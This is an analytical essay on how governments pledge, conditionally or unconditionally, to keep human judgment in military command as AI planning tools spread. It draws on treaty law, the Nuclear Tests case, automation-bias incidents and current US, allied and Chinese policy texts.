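# Conditional and unconditional pledges to keep human judgment in military command

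## Human judgment in military command and what a pledge about it covers

Some governments have pledged that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), will make certain military decisions. A pledge here means any public promise by a state about its own conduct, whether in a speech, a ministry's directive, a statute or a treaty. It can be conditional, binding the state only as long as its rivals show the same restraint, or unconditional, binding it whatever they do. Either kind is worth little unless it is clear what it means for a person to decide, which needs explaining when software drafts a headquarters' plans.

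Suppose that on the second day of a war, a theatre commander, the officer in charge of a country's forces across a region, learns that enemy missile launchers have left their shelters and will be gone in twelve minutes. A planning system has a strike plan ready. It lists the launchers in the order to hit them, the aircraft to use, the refuelling points, and the radar stations to jam on the way in. One of those stations belongs to a neighbouring country that has so far stayed out of the war.

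How much of the decision is the commander's own depends on how the headquarters uses the AI. If the AI only informs, it tracks the launchers and estimates how long they will stay in the open, and the staff writes the plan but may finish it too late. If the AI recommends, it produces a finished plan and the commander approves it on a screen, as she approved nearly all of the previous sixty. If the AI decides, the pilots receive their orders at the same time as the commander learns of them.

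Unless the AI itself decides, a government could truthfully say that a human approved the strike, but approval alone is not human judgment. Human judgment requires a person who has the authority, information and time to weigh a decision, and who can refuse it. The commander in the example has the authority, but she may not have had time to notice the neutral country's radar. Delegation therefore includes not only an AI issuing its own orders but also a commander following its advice so routinely that nobody weighs it, even if she signs the order.

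### Nuclear launch, operational command and weapon release

Promises about AI and the military often group together decisions of very different scale. The largest is whether to launch nuclear weapons, a decision that belongs to a head of state or a handful of people and may never arise. Agreement is easiest on this decision, and in 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, links that statement to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to pass on a computer's warning of an American missile attack because he rightly believed it was false. But Petrov was deciding what to tell his superiors and had no power to launch anything, so a pledge that covers only launch authority would still allow a machine to do a job like his.

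The release of individual weapons is at the other end of the scale. Each decision concerns a single strike, such as whether a drone hits a particular vehicle, and a war may involve many thousands of them. Most of the diplomacy has focused on this level. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, according to Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*. In November 2026 a conference of the treaty's members ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, because of American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

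Operational and strategic command falls between the two. It covers decisions about where to attack, with which forces and in what sequence, and when to widen or stop a war. The theatre commander's twelve minutes belong here. A glossary that American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with China, published by Brookings (2024), distinguishes command, the authority to give orders, from control, the act of directing forces. Under this distinction, people or systems can carry out control on a commander's behalf without holding any authority themselves. A planning AI that sends instructions to aircraft is formally exercising control. But if nobody has weighed the plan behind those instructions, command has passed to the AI too, even if a human still formally holds it.

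Existing rules fit this middle level poorly. The Pentagon sorts weapons by who selects the target, and calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. It is unclear where AI that plans and carries out multi-step operations would fit, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). American legislators have begun to treat the levels separately. The Senate's 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would forbid using AI to decide on nuclear use, forbid using it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and write testing rules for autonomous weapons into law. The draft does not specify what that human judgment would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes.

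A general promise that humans will stay in control can therefore hold at one level of command and not at another. An air force might require a pilot's consent for every missile while software plans the whole campaign. Another might have its officers plan the campaign but let drones select their own targets.

### Why commanders defer

Militaries already use AI planning tools at levels of command well above the single weapon. NATO announced in August 2026 that its version of the Maven Smart System, an AI command-and-control platform, had reached full operational capability; about 550 people had used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). The Pentagon's Thunderforge project aims to give military planners AI-assisted planning and automated workflows. According to Project Ploughshares, some developers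 hope this will lead to "agentic warfare", in which AI systems pursue a goal on their own and need people only for a final approval.

A series of US Air Force experiments called DASH provides the clearest numbers on why a commander might give that approval without much thought. In the second experiment, in 2025, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of humans alone (Henley, 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*). In the third, held in Las Vegas that September, people and AI tools produced full courses of action, which are sequences of moves that account for risk, fuel, timing and routes. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the plans from the best of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard (Henley,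 *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

At face value, these figures make refusing an AI plan look reckless. If a commander must choose between an AI plan with a 97% chance of being sound and a staff plan with a 48% chance, refusing the AI plan is the better choice only if something about it persuades her that it is more than 52% likely to be unsound. To get there from the initial 3%, she would need a warning sign about 35 times as common in bad plans as in good ones, and few hunches are that reliable. The 19 minutes also count against refusing, because in the case of the launchers she does not have them.

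The comparison somewhat favours the AI tools because it sets the best of them against typical human performance, in a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) pointed out. The organisers saw no hallucinations (confident outputs with no basis in fact) in the third experiment, but TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gave a more guarded account of the testing. Still, there is little reason to expect the gap in speed to close.

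A more important limit is that the Air Force measured whether plans were viable, meaning that they would work, and not whether anyone should carry them out. The neutral country's radar bears on the second question. Military Strategy Magazine separates intelligence, the capacity to gather information and reason from it, from judgement, and argues that judgement matters more as machines make intelligence abundant. That seems right, but it is tempting to skip judgement when a machine scores highly on intelligence. Even sceptical operators came to trust the tools during the third DASH experiment. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. An officer who has two minutes rather than half an hour will probably approve such an output without building on it.

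Competition also encourages militaries to field systems before they understand the systems' limits, because, as Filler describes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, they fear that hesitation itself will become a strategic liability. The commander in the example is short of time partly because her enemy is quick, and she will have even less time if the enemy's staff also uses AI.

### Approval without judgment

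Four phrases for human control recur in discussions of military AI, and all come from the debate over weapons. A human "in the loop" must approve each target before the system can strike, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can step in. "Meaningful human control", which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still used in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), is a stricter standard. In the version that Brookings prints, operators must make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the action is lawful, and be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the American standard, from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the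 vagueness was deliberate because the right amount of judgment varies with the circumstances.

In *What kinds of human involvement are necessary* (2025), published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), PRIO researcher Jovana Davidovic objects that such phrases stay aspirational until a policy specifies why humans should be involved, what kind of involvement they should have, and over what. The objection is especially strong for a pledge between rivals, because two governments can sign the same vague sentence and each run its headquarters as it likes.

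An incident in the spring of 2026 shows that the presence of humans can guarantee little. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military during the American war with Iran that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept it. The report was false because an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered. One source thought the episode had almost started a war. As Keating points out, no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the error surfaced, so the case is weak evidence about the software. But people held every post in the chain, and no weapon chose its own target, so neither a pledge on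 nuclear launch nor a pledge on autonomous weapons would have applied.

Keating attributes the episode to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and overlook problems it has not flagged. The same article cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it erred as much as 10% of the time. A high volume of targets makes this worse. With the help of Maven, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers may have cleared many of those targets in advance and shared the work, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, but it gives an idea of how quickly people may have to exercise the judgment that a pledge promises. Witnesses told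 Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

An AI system that presents three plans has already discarded the others, and even with more time the commander may never learn that one of them was to wait. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that a person who loses control over which options are presented also loses control over the reasoning, and that oversight may be illusory if the human sees only the machine's inputs. On that view, the commander needs an independent source of information, such as a staff officer who knows the border and has not read the AI's plan.

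Filler reports that the United States and several allies increasingly locate human control in the planning stage. On this view, a commander who authorises a system to engage certain kinds of target within set limits exercises judgment in setting those limits and delegates only the execution. Militaries have long pre-delegated authority in this way. The argument is persuasive for weapon release, where a person can settle the limits days ahead. It is less persuasive for operational command, where the decision is the plan and its limits. If an AI drafted both and the commander merely approved them, no human weighed the options at an earlier stage.

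Counting refusals also would not reliably show an outsider whether a commander is paying attention. If a system is right 97 times in 100, an attentive commander would approve about 97 of every 100 plans and an inattentive one would approve all 100. A rival's intelligence service would struggle to tell the two apart.

### The parts of a pledge

Any pledge to keep human judgment in military command has six parts: who makes it, to whom, which decision it covers, how long it lasts, what legal form it takes, and what would release the party from it. Many public statements specify only some of these.

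A pledge may come from a president, a defence ministry, a legislature or an alliance, and a president's pledge does not necessarily bind the next president. It may be made to a rival, an ally or the state's own citizens and soldiers, which affects who can complain if it is broken. A rival that was promised nothing has no standing to call the breach a betrayal, though it may still take note. The pledge should name which of the three levels of decision it covers, or name all three, since a promise about "the use of force" could refer to waging a campaign or to firing a single weapon.

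How easily a government can change its mind depends on both the duration and the legal form of its pledge. Directive 3000.09 is an internal Pentagon policy, so the executive can change it without Congress, which it could not do if the same words were in a statute. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary with concerns about a rapid revision, and asked what would protect servicemembers and allies if the new text curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgment.

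The equipment itself will seldom stop a government from breaking its pledge. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each strike. Just Security observes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it be. A planning system can likewise go from recommending to deciding through a change in procedure, which satellites could not detect.

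The last part of a pledge is the release, which says when the promiser is no longer bound. A pledge can expire on a set date, allow withdrawal after notice, or let a senior official waive it in an emergency. It can also lapse when a rival does some stated thing, such as handing its own command decisions to AI. Whether to include this last kind of release is a hard choice. Without it, commanders must keep weighing each plan even though the enemy's software may act without human approval, and the launchers may be gone before they finish. But including it makes a government's restraint depend on what happens inside a foreign headquarters, where it cannot easily see whether people are still making the decisions.

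## What makes a pledge conditional or unconditional

A pledge is conditional if its terms let it lapse or loosen when a rival does, or fails to do, a stated thing. Otherwise it is unconditional. Nothing else about the pledge, including its scope and duration, affects the classification. A government that promises to keep officers deciding on air strikes over one province for one year has made an unconditional pledge, though one of limited use, as long as nothing the enemy does would release the government early. A promise to keep humans in charge of every military decision forever is conditional if it adds "provided that our adversaries do the same".

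### Triggers

The trigger of a conditional pledge is the event that releases a state from it. The wording about adversaries leaves most of the trigger undefined. It does not specify which adversaries count, or who decides whether they have delegated and on what evidence. It also leaves open whether the state would be free only against the offender or against everybody, and whether the pledge would apply again if the offender went back to human judgment.

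Conditions in older agreements differ in how broadly they release states from their obligations. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first. This released a state from the ban only toward that enemy. The *Convention (IV) Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) released states much more broadly, because its rules applied only if every state fighting in the war was a party to it. Lawyers call this a *si omnes* ("if all") clause. If even one small belligerent had never joined, the rules did not bind the others, even in their dealings with one another.

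The triggers also differed in kind. The reservations to the Geneva Protocol depended on what a rival's forces actually did, while the *si omnes* clause depended only on whether each belligerent had accepted the treaty. A state that accepted the treaty and then broke every rule would not have set off the clause.

For AI in command, a trigger based on a rival's promises is much easier to check than one based on its conduct, since promises are public. But a rival could formally keep its promise while its officers approved every plan unread, and the first state would still be bound. If the rival kept careful human judgment but refused to say so, the first state would be released although nobody had delegated anything. A trigger based on conduct avoids both problems, but the pledging government would usually have to guess at its rival's conduct, and if it wanted to be free of the pledge, it would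 be tempted to guess that the rival had delegated.

Some texts make an obligation depend on both a promise and conduct by the other side. Article 2 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, obliges parties to apply the rules to a state outside the treaty if that state "accepts and applies" them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* points out that this provision now has little practical effect because every state is a party.

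### Limits that do not depend on a rival

Many pledges contain limits that look reciprocal because a rival is the reason for them. For example, the United States has at times renounced anti-personnel landmines everywhere except on the Korean Peninsula. The exception exists because of North Korea, but it only limits where the pledge applies. Under its terms, nothing North Korea does would widen or remove it.

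A state can also make a pledge depend on its own readiness. A defence ministry might promise to keep officers weighing every campaign plan until its planning software passes a reliability test. The ministry's release from the pledge would then depend on its own engineers. The pledge would still be unconditional even if fear of a rival persuaded the ministry to declare the test passed early, though that risk is a good reason to have someone outside the ministry run the test.

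An expiry date works in a similar way. A government will look at its rivals before it renews a two-year pledge, but their behaviour does not affect the pledge until the two years are up. This has some of the appeal of a trigger for a cautious government, because it limits how long the state can be bound by a restraint that its rivals do not share, and nobody has to prove what happened in a foreign headquarters.

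Entry-into-force clauses delay the start of a duty. The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, distinguish a "contracting State", which has agreed to be bound by a treaty that may not yet be in force, from a "party", for which the treaty is in force. President George H. W. Bush used such a delay in 1991, when he promised to give up the use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, from the day a global ban took effect. Such a clause can contain a hidden reciprocity condition. If a treaty on AI in command could not take effect until a named rival had ratified it, the duty would depend on that rival's promise to begin, but the clause would have no further effect once the treaty was in force.

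Clauses on "supreme interests" are the easiest to mistake for reciprocity. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. A rival's violation could be such an event, but so could other events, and the withdrawing state decides what qualifies. A violation does not release any party automatically. The state must give three months' notice and explain its reasons, and it then leaves the whole treaty. This process would not help a commander with twelve minutes to decide, though a pledge with a well-drafted trigger might release her immediately.

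The general law of treaties can supply a condition that a treaty's text omits. An early report to the International Law Commission listed continued performance by the other party among the conditions implied in all treaties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties adopted a narrower rule, under which a serious enough breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty. The rule does not apply to provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. A treaty on human judgment in command might or might not qualify for this exception, since its purpose would be partly to protect civilians and partly to prevent accidental wars. Negotiators who want an unconditional duty should therefore state explicitly that it holds even if another party breaks it.

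### Duties "in all circumstances"

The best-known example of such wording is in the laws of war, where it took a long time to develop. *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), by the political scientist Bryan Peeler for the Lieber Institute, recounts how the Lieber Code of 1863, an early codification of the rules, took reciprocity for granted. Armies were to treat prisoners humanely partly so that the enemy would do the same, and the Code allowed some reprisals. The founders of the ICRC distrusted this logic because it made a wounded soldier's safety depend on the behaviour of his own side.

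States gradually accepted that they must obey humanitarian law even if their enemies do not. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war already required states to respect it "in all circumstances". In 1949 the diplomats who updated the Geneva Conventions put the same phrase in the first article of all four, left out the *si omnes* clause, and banned reprisals against the people whom the Conventions protect. Jean Pictet's commentary rejected the idea that the Conventions apply only if the other side observes them, according to a Lieber Institute article. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* includes the rule that the obligation to respect humanitarian law does not depend on reciprocity. A state whose soldiers are tortured in captivity may not torture its own prisoners in return, but it can respond by other means, such as sanctions or prosecutions.

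Peeler argues that reciprocity nevertheless survived. In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) he separates three types:

- **Specific reciprocity** is a direct exchange, in which one side holds its fire because the other did. The prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine are a current example.
- **Diffuse reciprocity** rests on long-term expectations. A state complies because it wants a good reputation and a share in a system that others also uphold, and it expects no immediate return from this particular enemy.
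- **Strategic reciprocity** is restraint that pays. It may win allies, earn the cooperation of civilians, or strengthen a later complaint about the treatment of the state's own soldiers.

The types overlap, and Peeler has drawn the lines differently elsewhere. Peeler, in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, takes the distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity from the political scientist Robert Keohane, then divides the specific type into legal and strategic. Legal reciprocity is a condition written into an agreement. Strategic reciprocity is a policy that a government can adopt whatever the agreement says. The book's version is more useful for classifying pledges, because only legal reciprocity makes a pledge conditional. (The philosopher Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, uses the word in yet another sense.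 He means that combatants must be able to imagine changing places with the people they target, which has nothing to do with whether a rival complies.)

American policy on prisoners shows how much can depend on expectations that a treaty's text does not mention. In Vietnam, the United States treated captured Viet Cong as prisoners of war, although the Viet Cong did not follow the rules. After the attacks of September 2001, it refused that status to Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees, and some officials argued that groups which ignored the law could not claim its protection. The same convention was in force both times. According to Peeler, the policies differed because the Viet Cong and North Vietnam held American prisoners and could make them suffer, while a group with few American captives had little to threaten. Two cases cannot establish this, and the governments also differed in outlook. But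 the contrast is hard to explain if officials looked only at the wording of their duty.

An unconditional duty can rest on expected reciprocity, because a state's reasons for making a promise are separate from the events that would release it. A government may leave out a release condition because it hopes its restraint will encourage others. In Vietnam the United States extended protection first, hoping for the same in return, which Peeler calls positive reciprocity. If the hope fails, the government may regret its promise, but the text still binds it. A state that doubts others will reciprocate may also decline to make the promise at all. The United States and Britain hesitated over the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions partly because they doubted that irregular fighters would reciprocate.

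### When one government's declaration binds it

Governments make many of their statements about AI in command alone, not in treaties, but such a declaration can still create a legal duty. The leading authority is the *Nuclear Tests* case, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1974) decided after Australia asked it to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific.

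France refused to take part in the case, but its officials kept talking about the tests outside court. In June 1974 the French embassy in New Zealand wrote that the coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last. In July the French president told a press conference that they would be the last. In October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975, and he agreed when someone remarked that he had not added "in the normal course of events". Australia's attorney-general still thought France was reserving the right to test, but the court read the statements as a whole and held that they bound France, so there was no dispute left to decide.

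By the court's reasoning, a state can bind itself by publicly declaring something, in speech or in writing, with the intention of being bound. No other state has to offer anything in return, accept the declaration or even reply. A unilateral declaration can therefore be less conditional than a treaty, because no other state's failure to perform can cancel it.

Intention is the weak point, because France had never accepted that the law required it to stop, and the court inferred its intention largely from what officials told the press and the UN. In two 1986 cases, the court looked for a similar intention in other governments' declarations and found none. A firm statement at a press conference may therefore not create a legal duty.

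The International Law Commission (2006) summarised the court's decisions and the practice of states in ten Guiding Principles. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office, while other officials need authority in their own field. A declaration must be clear and specific to bind the state, and if its scope is in doubt, it is read narrowly. It creates no duties for other states unless they clearly accept them, so a government cannot oblige its rivals to keep human judgment just by promising to do so itself.

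Many existing formulas would fall short of these standards, including the Pentagon's deliberately vague "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Commission had doubts even about more formal texts, such as the security assurances that the permanent members of the UN Security Council gave to states without nuclear weapons in April 1995. It remarked that the content of those statements justified the recipients' scepticism about whether the statements were binding. A president who told the UN that no AI system would ever issue orders to the country's forces would come much closer to creating a duty. Even then, a court would probably hold the country only to those exact words. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to revive its 1970s case, but the ICJ refused because the French undertaking had covered only atmospheric tests.

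### Unconditional does not mean irrevocable

A state can also take back an unconditional pledge. In *Nuclear Tests* the ICJ held only that France had not reserved "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". The International Law Commission turned this into a general principle: a state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration that has created legal obligations. The Commission's open-ended list of factors for judging whether a revocation is arbitrary includes any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

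Suppose a government has promised unconditionally to keep officers weighing every operational plan, and then learns that its rival has delegated this work to machines. If the promise allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, the government could give notice. If it did not, and a neighbour had relied on it by keeping its own headquarters free of automation, revoking it would be harder to defend. The government might argue that the rival's delegation is a fundamental change of circumstances. However, the Commission took that test from treaty law, which requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and anyone making such a promise today can foresee that rivals may delegate. A government that wants to be released if a rival delegates should write that trigger into its pledge, which makes the pledge conditional.

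Drafters can also limit when a state may withdraw from a pledge. The Geneva Conventions allow states to leave but restrict their power to do so during an armed conflict, as the ILA Reporter notes. A withdrawal announced in wartime takes effect only after peace has returned and the protected people have gone home. A pledge on human judgment could follow this model, allowing a government to withdraw after a peacetime debate but not during a war.

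Many pledges are purely political, and a government can drop them without breaching any legal duty. Whether a pledge is legally binding does not depend on whether it is conditional. A treaty can create a binding duty that applies only under certain conditions, and a government can make an unconditional promise in a speech without taking on any legal duty.

### Three hard cases

In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never "at any time and under any circumstances" to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It also proposed a summit at which all states would agree not to use them, and in 1994 it submitted a draft treaty on no first use, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but it did not make its own promise depend on either. The promise not to go first is therefore unconditional.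 However, China would be free to use nuclear weapons once another state had, so as a pledge on nuclear use in general, the promise is conditional. Whether a pledge counts as conditional depends on which act it is supposed to prevent. With AI in command that act is delegation, so a promise never to be the first to delegate would be conditional. An unconditional promise can also be revoked, and the South China Morning Post reported that Sha Zukang, a former Chinese disarmament ambassador, had called for a review of China's.

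India's nuclear doctrine, as its Prime Minister's Office (2003) summarised it, also promises no first use, but India keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. The promise is therefore conditional, because an enemy's conduct could release India from it even if the enemy had not used a nuclear weapon. India would also judge how large an attack must be to count as "major".

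The last case is a pledge that does not mention rivals, made by a government known to be watching them. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It set no condition, although it urged other countries to follow. Such a pledge is unconditional, because a trigger counts only if the terms state it. A rival's planners may reasonably expect the government to revoke the pledge if nobody follows, but they would be predicting a political decision that the government would have to make openly and defend.

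The table sets out the main kinds of condition and limit.

| Kind of condition or limit | Example | What releases the state | Conditional on a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's conduct | Reservations to the Geneva Protocol; India's exception for chemical and biological attack | A rival does the stated thing | Yes |
| Rival's promise | *Si omnes* clause of 1907 | A belligerent is not a party to the treaty | Yes |
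| Rival's promise and conduct | Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions, for states outside the treaty | The outside state does not accept the rules, or does not apply them | Yes |
| Breach rule in general treaty law | A treaty that is silent about violations | Another party commits a serious enough breach | Yes, by law and not by the text |
| Place | Korean exception for landmines | The state acts inside the excepted area | No |
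| Own readiness | Human planning until software passes a test | The state's own systems meet the standard | No |
| Expiry date | A two-year pledge | The date arrives | No |
| Entry into force | Bush's 1991 promise on chemical weapons | Nothing; the duty has not started until the treaty does | Only if a named rival must ratify first |
| "Supreme interests" | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The state decides that events threaten those interests, and gives notice | No, though a rival's conduct may be the reason |
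| None stated | China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first | Only revocation, which must not be arbitrary if the pledge is legally binding | No |

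## What states have promised about AI in command, and on what conditions

Almost no government has openly made its promises about AI and the use of force conditional on what rivals do. The clearest promises concern nuclear launch. Promises about other decisions are weaker because they use words such as "appropriate", which each government interprets for itself. The United States has published the most detailed texts, and in 2026 it began to rewrite them.

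### Nuclear launch

The broadest American promise is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's public statement of nuclear policy. It committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and assessments a president receives before deciding. It would therefore cover an officer in the position of Petrov, who had to decide whether to pass on a computer's warning.

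In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise, in a paper for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. British policy on defence AI from the same year added that humans would keep political control of the country's nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems. The promises are unconditional, because nothing Russia or China does would release the three governments under these terms. They are also statements of policy, which a later government could replace.

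In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers less than the 2022 review, because it leaves out the steps that inform the decision. Either president could honour the affirmation while personally deciding to launch on the basis of an automated missile warning that no officer had checked. It is also doubtful that the affirmation is legally binding, since the International Law Commission's principles require a clear and specific undertaking, and affirming a need is less than that. The affirmation is unconditional even though the two presidents made it together, because neither made his part depend on the other's conduct.

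Congress has put part of the American promise into statute. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 states that the military's use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That provision covers the execution of an order but barely addresses the advice behind it. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule. Its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

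Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons eight days before the committee finished drafting its bill, but the committee did not adopt it. The bill would therefore cover less of the process than the 2022 review, though it would bind the government more tightly. Under the bill, an AI system could choose the targets and draft the options, and the president would comply by picking one in the few minutes available.

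States without nuclear weapons have pressed for more. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Well over a hundred states voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against. The United States did not withdraw its 2022 promise by voting no, since a government can keep humans in charge of its weapons while opposing a rule set by the General Assembly.

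On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, and warned about AI in command and in early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The parties have already renounced nuclear weapons, so their declaration adds no pledge of their own about launch decisions.

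It is unclear how much of the American position from 2022 and 2024 the Trump administration still accepts. Its main policy on military AI is NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026. The public text mentions neither nuclear weapons nor human judgment, but it rescinds Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued in October 2024, together with "associated guidance". A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the nuclear steps described in the 2022 review. That prohibition has presumably been rescinded too.

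The memorandum did not cancel the posture review or the affirmation with Xi, which are separate documents, and a president cannot rescind the 2025 statute. The White House also ordered a classified annex, which might contain a nuclear rule. A rival who cannot read that rule has no reason to rely on it, so it would not count as a pledge.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American text on force in general is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme. Among other things, the revision clarified which autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

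The directive's central requirement is weaker than it seems because it covers only how weapons are designed. According to the Department of Defense summary, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. A weapon with a clear display and a working abort button could meet this requirement even if its operator approved every target without reviewing it. A separate sentence covers conduct, requiring the people who authorise or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, though "care" is as open to interpretation as "judgment".

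The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may also leave out planning software. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, the directive would cover much of the software in the theatre commander's headquarters. It would still have gaps, because the 2023 text requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles but, as NOTUS notes, does not set out specific protocols for testing it.

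No clause in the directive mentions a rival, so the promise is unconditional under the definitions used here. It does contain a release, because the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The standard of human judgment would still apply, but senior officials would no longer have the review in which to check whether a new weapon meets it. A rival's success with autonomous weapons could easily count as an urgent need, but so could a shortage of ammunition, so the waiver is not a trigger.

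Compliance with internal policy is also uneven. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed Pentagon projects that use AI, including some for target recognition. Officials acknowledged that the projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The finding concerns those guidelines generally and does not show that anyone breached Directive 3000.09, but it is a reason not to assume that practice matches the wording of an internal policy.

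### Other governments' wording

American allies have chosen similar terms with slightly different meanings. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares several of them. Britain's rules on military AI, from November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight", while its broader policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

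The differences could matter to the commander with twelve minutes to decide. An officer who watches a system work and can stop it is exercising oversight, even if she hasn't weighed the plan herself. Responsibility is an even weaker safeguard, because a government can hold her to account afterwards for a decision she had no time to make. But all three formulas contain the word "appropriate", and none sets a minimum that applies in every case.

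The United States tried to spread its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. The declaration is not legally binding and has no clause releasing states from its commitments. The first version included the promise about human involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the November version dropped it. States can therefore endorse the final text without promising anything specific about nuclear decisions, the area where the nuclear powers had come closest to agreement.

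Support for such texts had weakened by February 2026, when Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Fewer than half of the governments present signed its declaration of principles. The United States declined, although it had signed the outcome of the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. China declined, as it had in Seoul. The declaration was non-binding and did not require signatories to give up any weapon, so the burden of its commitments is unlikely to be the only reason governments declined to sign.

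China says it favours human control of weapons, but the ban it proposes is narrow. In a 2022 paper for the states negotiating on autonomous weapons, it separated "unacceptable" weapons, which it would prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which it would regulate. A weapon is unacceptable only if it has several features together, including operating without human control throughout its mission and being impossible to stop once started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover planning software, or a drone that selected its own targets but could be switched off. China has also distinguished between using autonomous weapons and developing them. The 2022 paper proposes terms for a future treaty, so it does not commit China to anything in the meantime.

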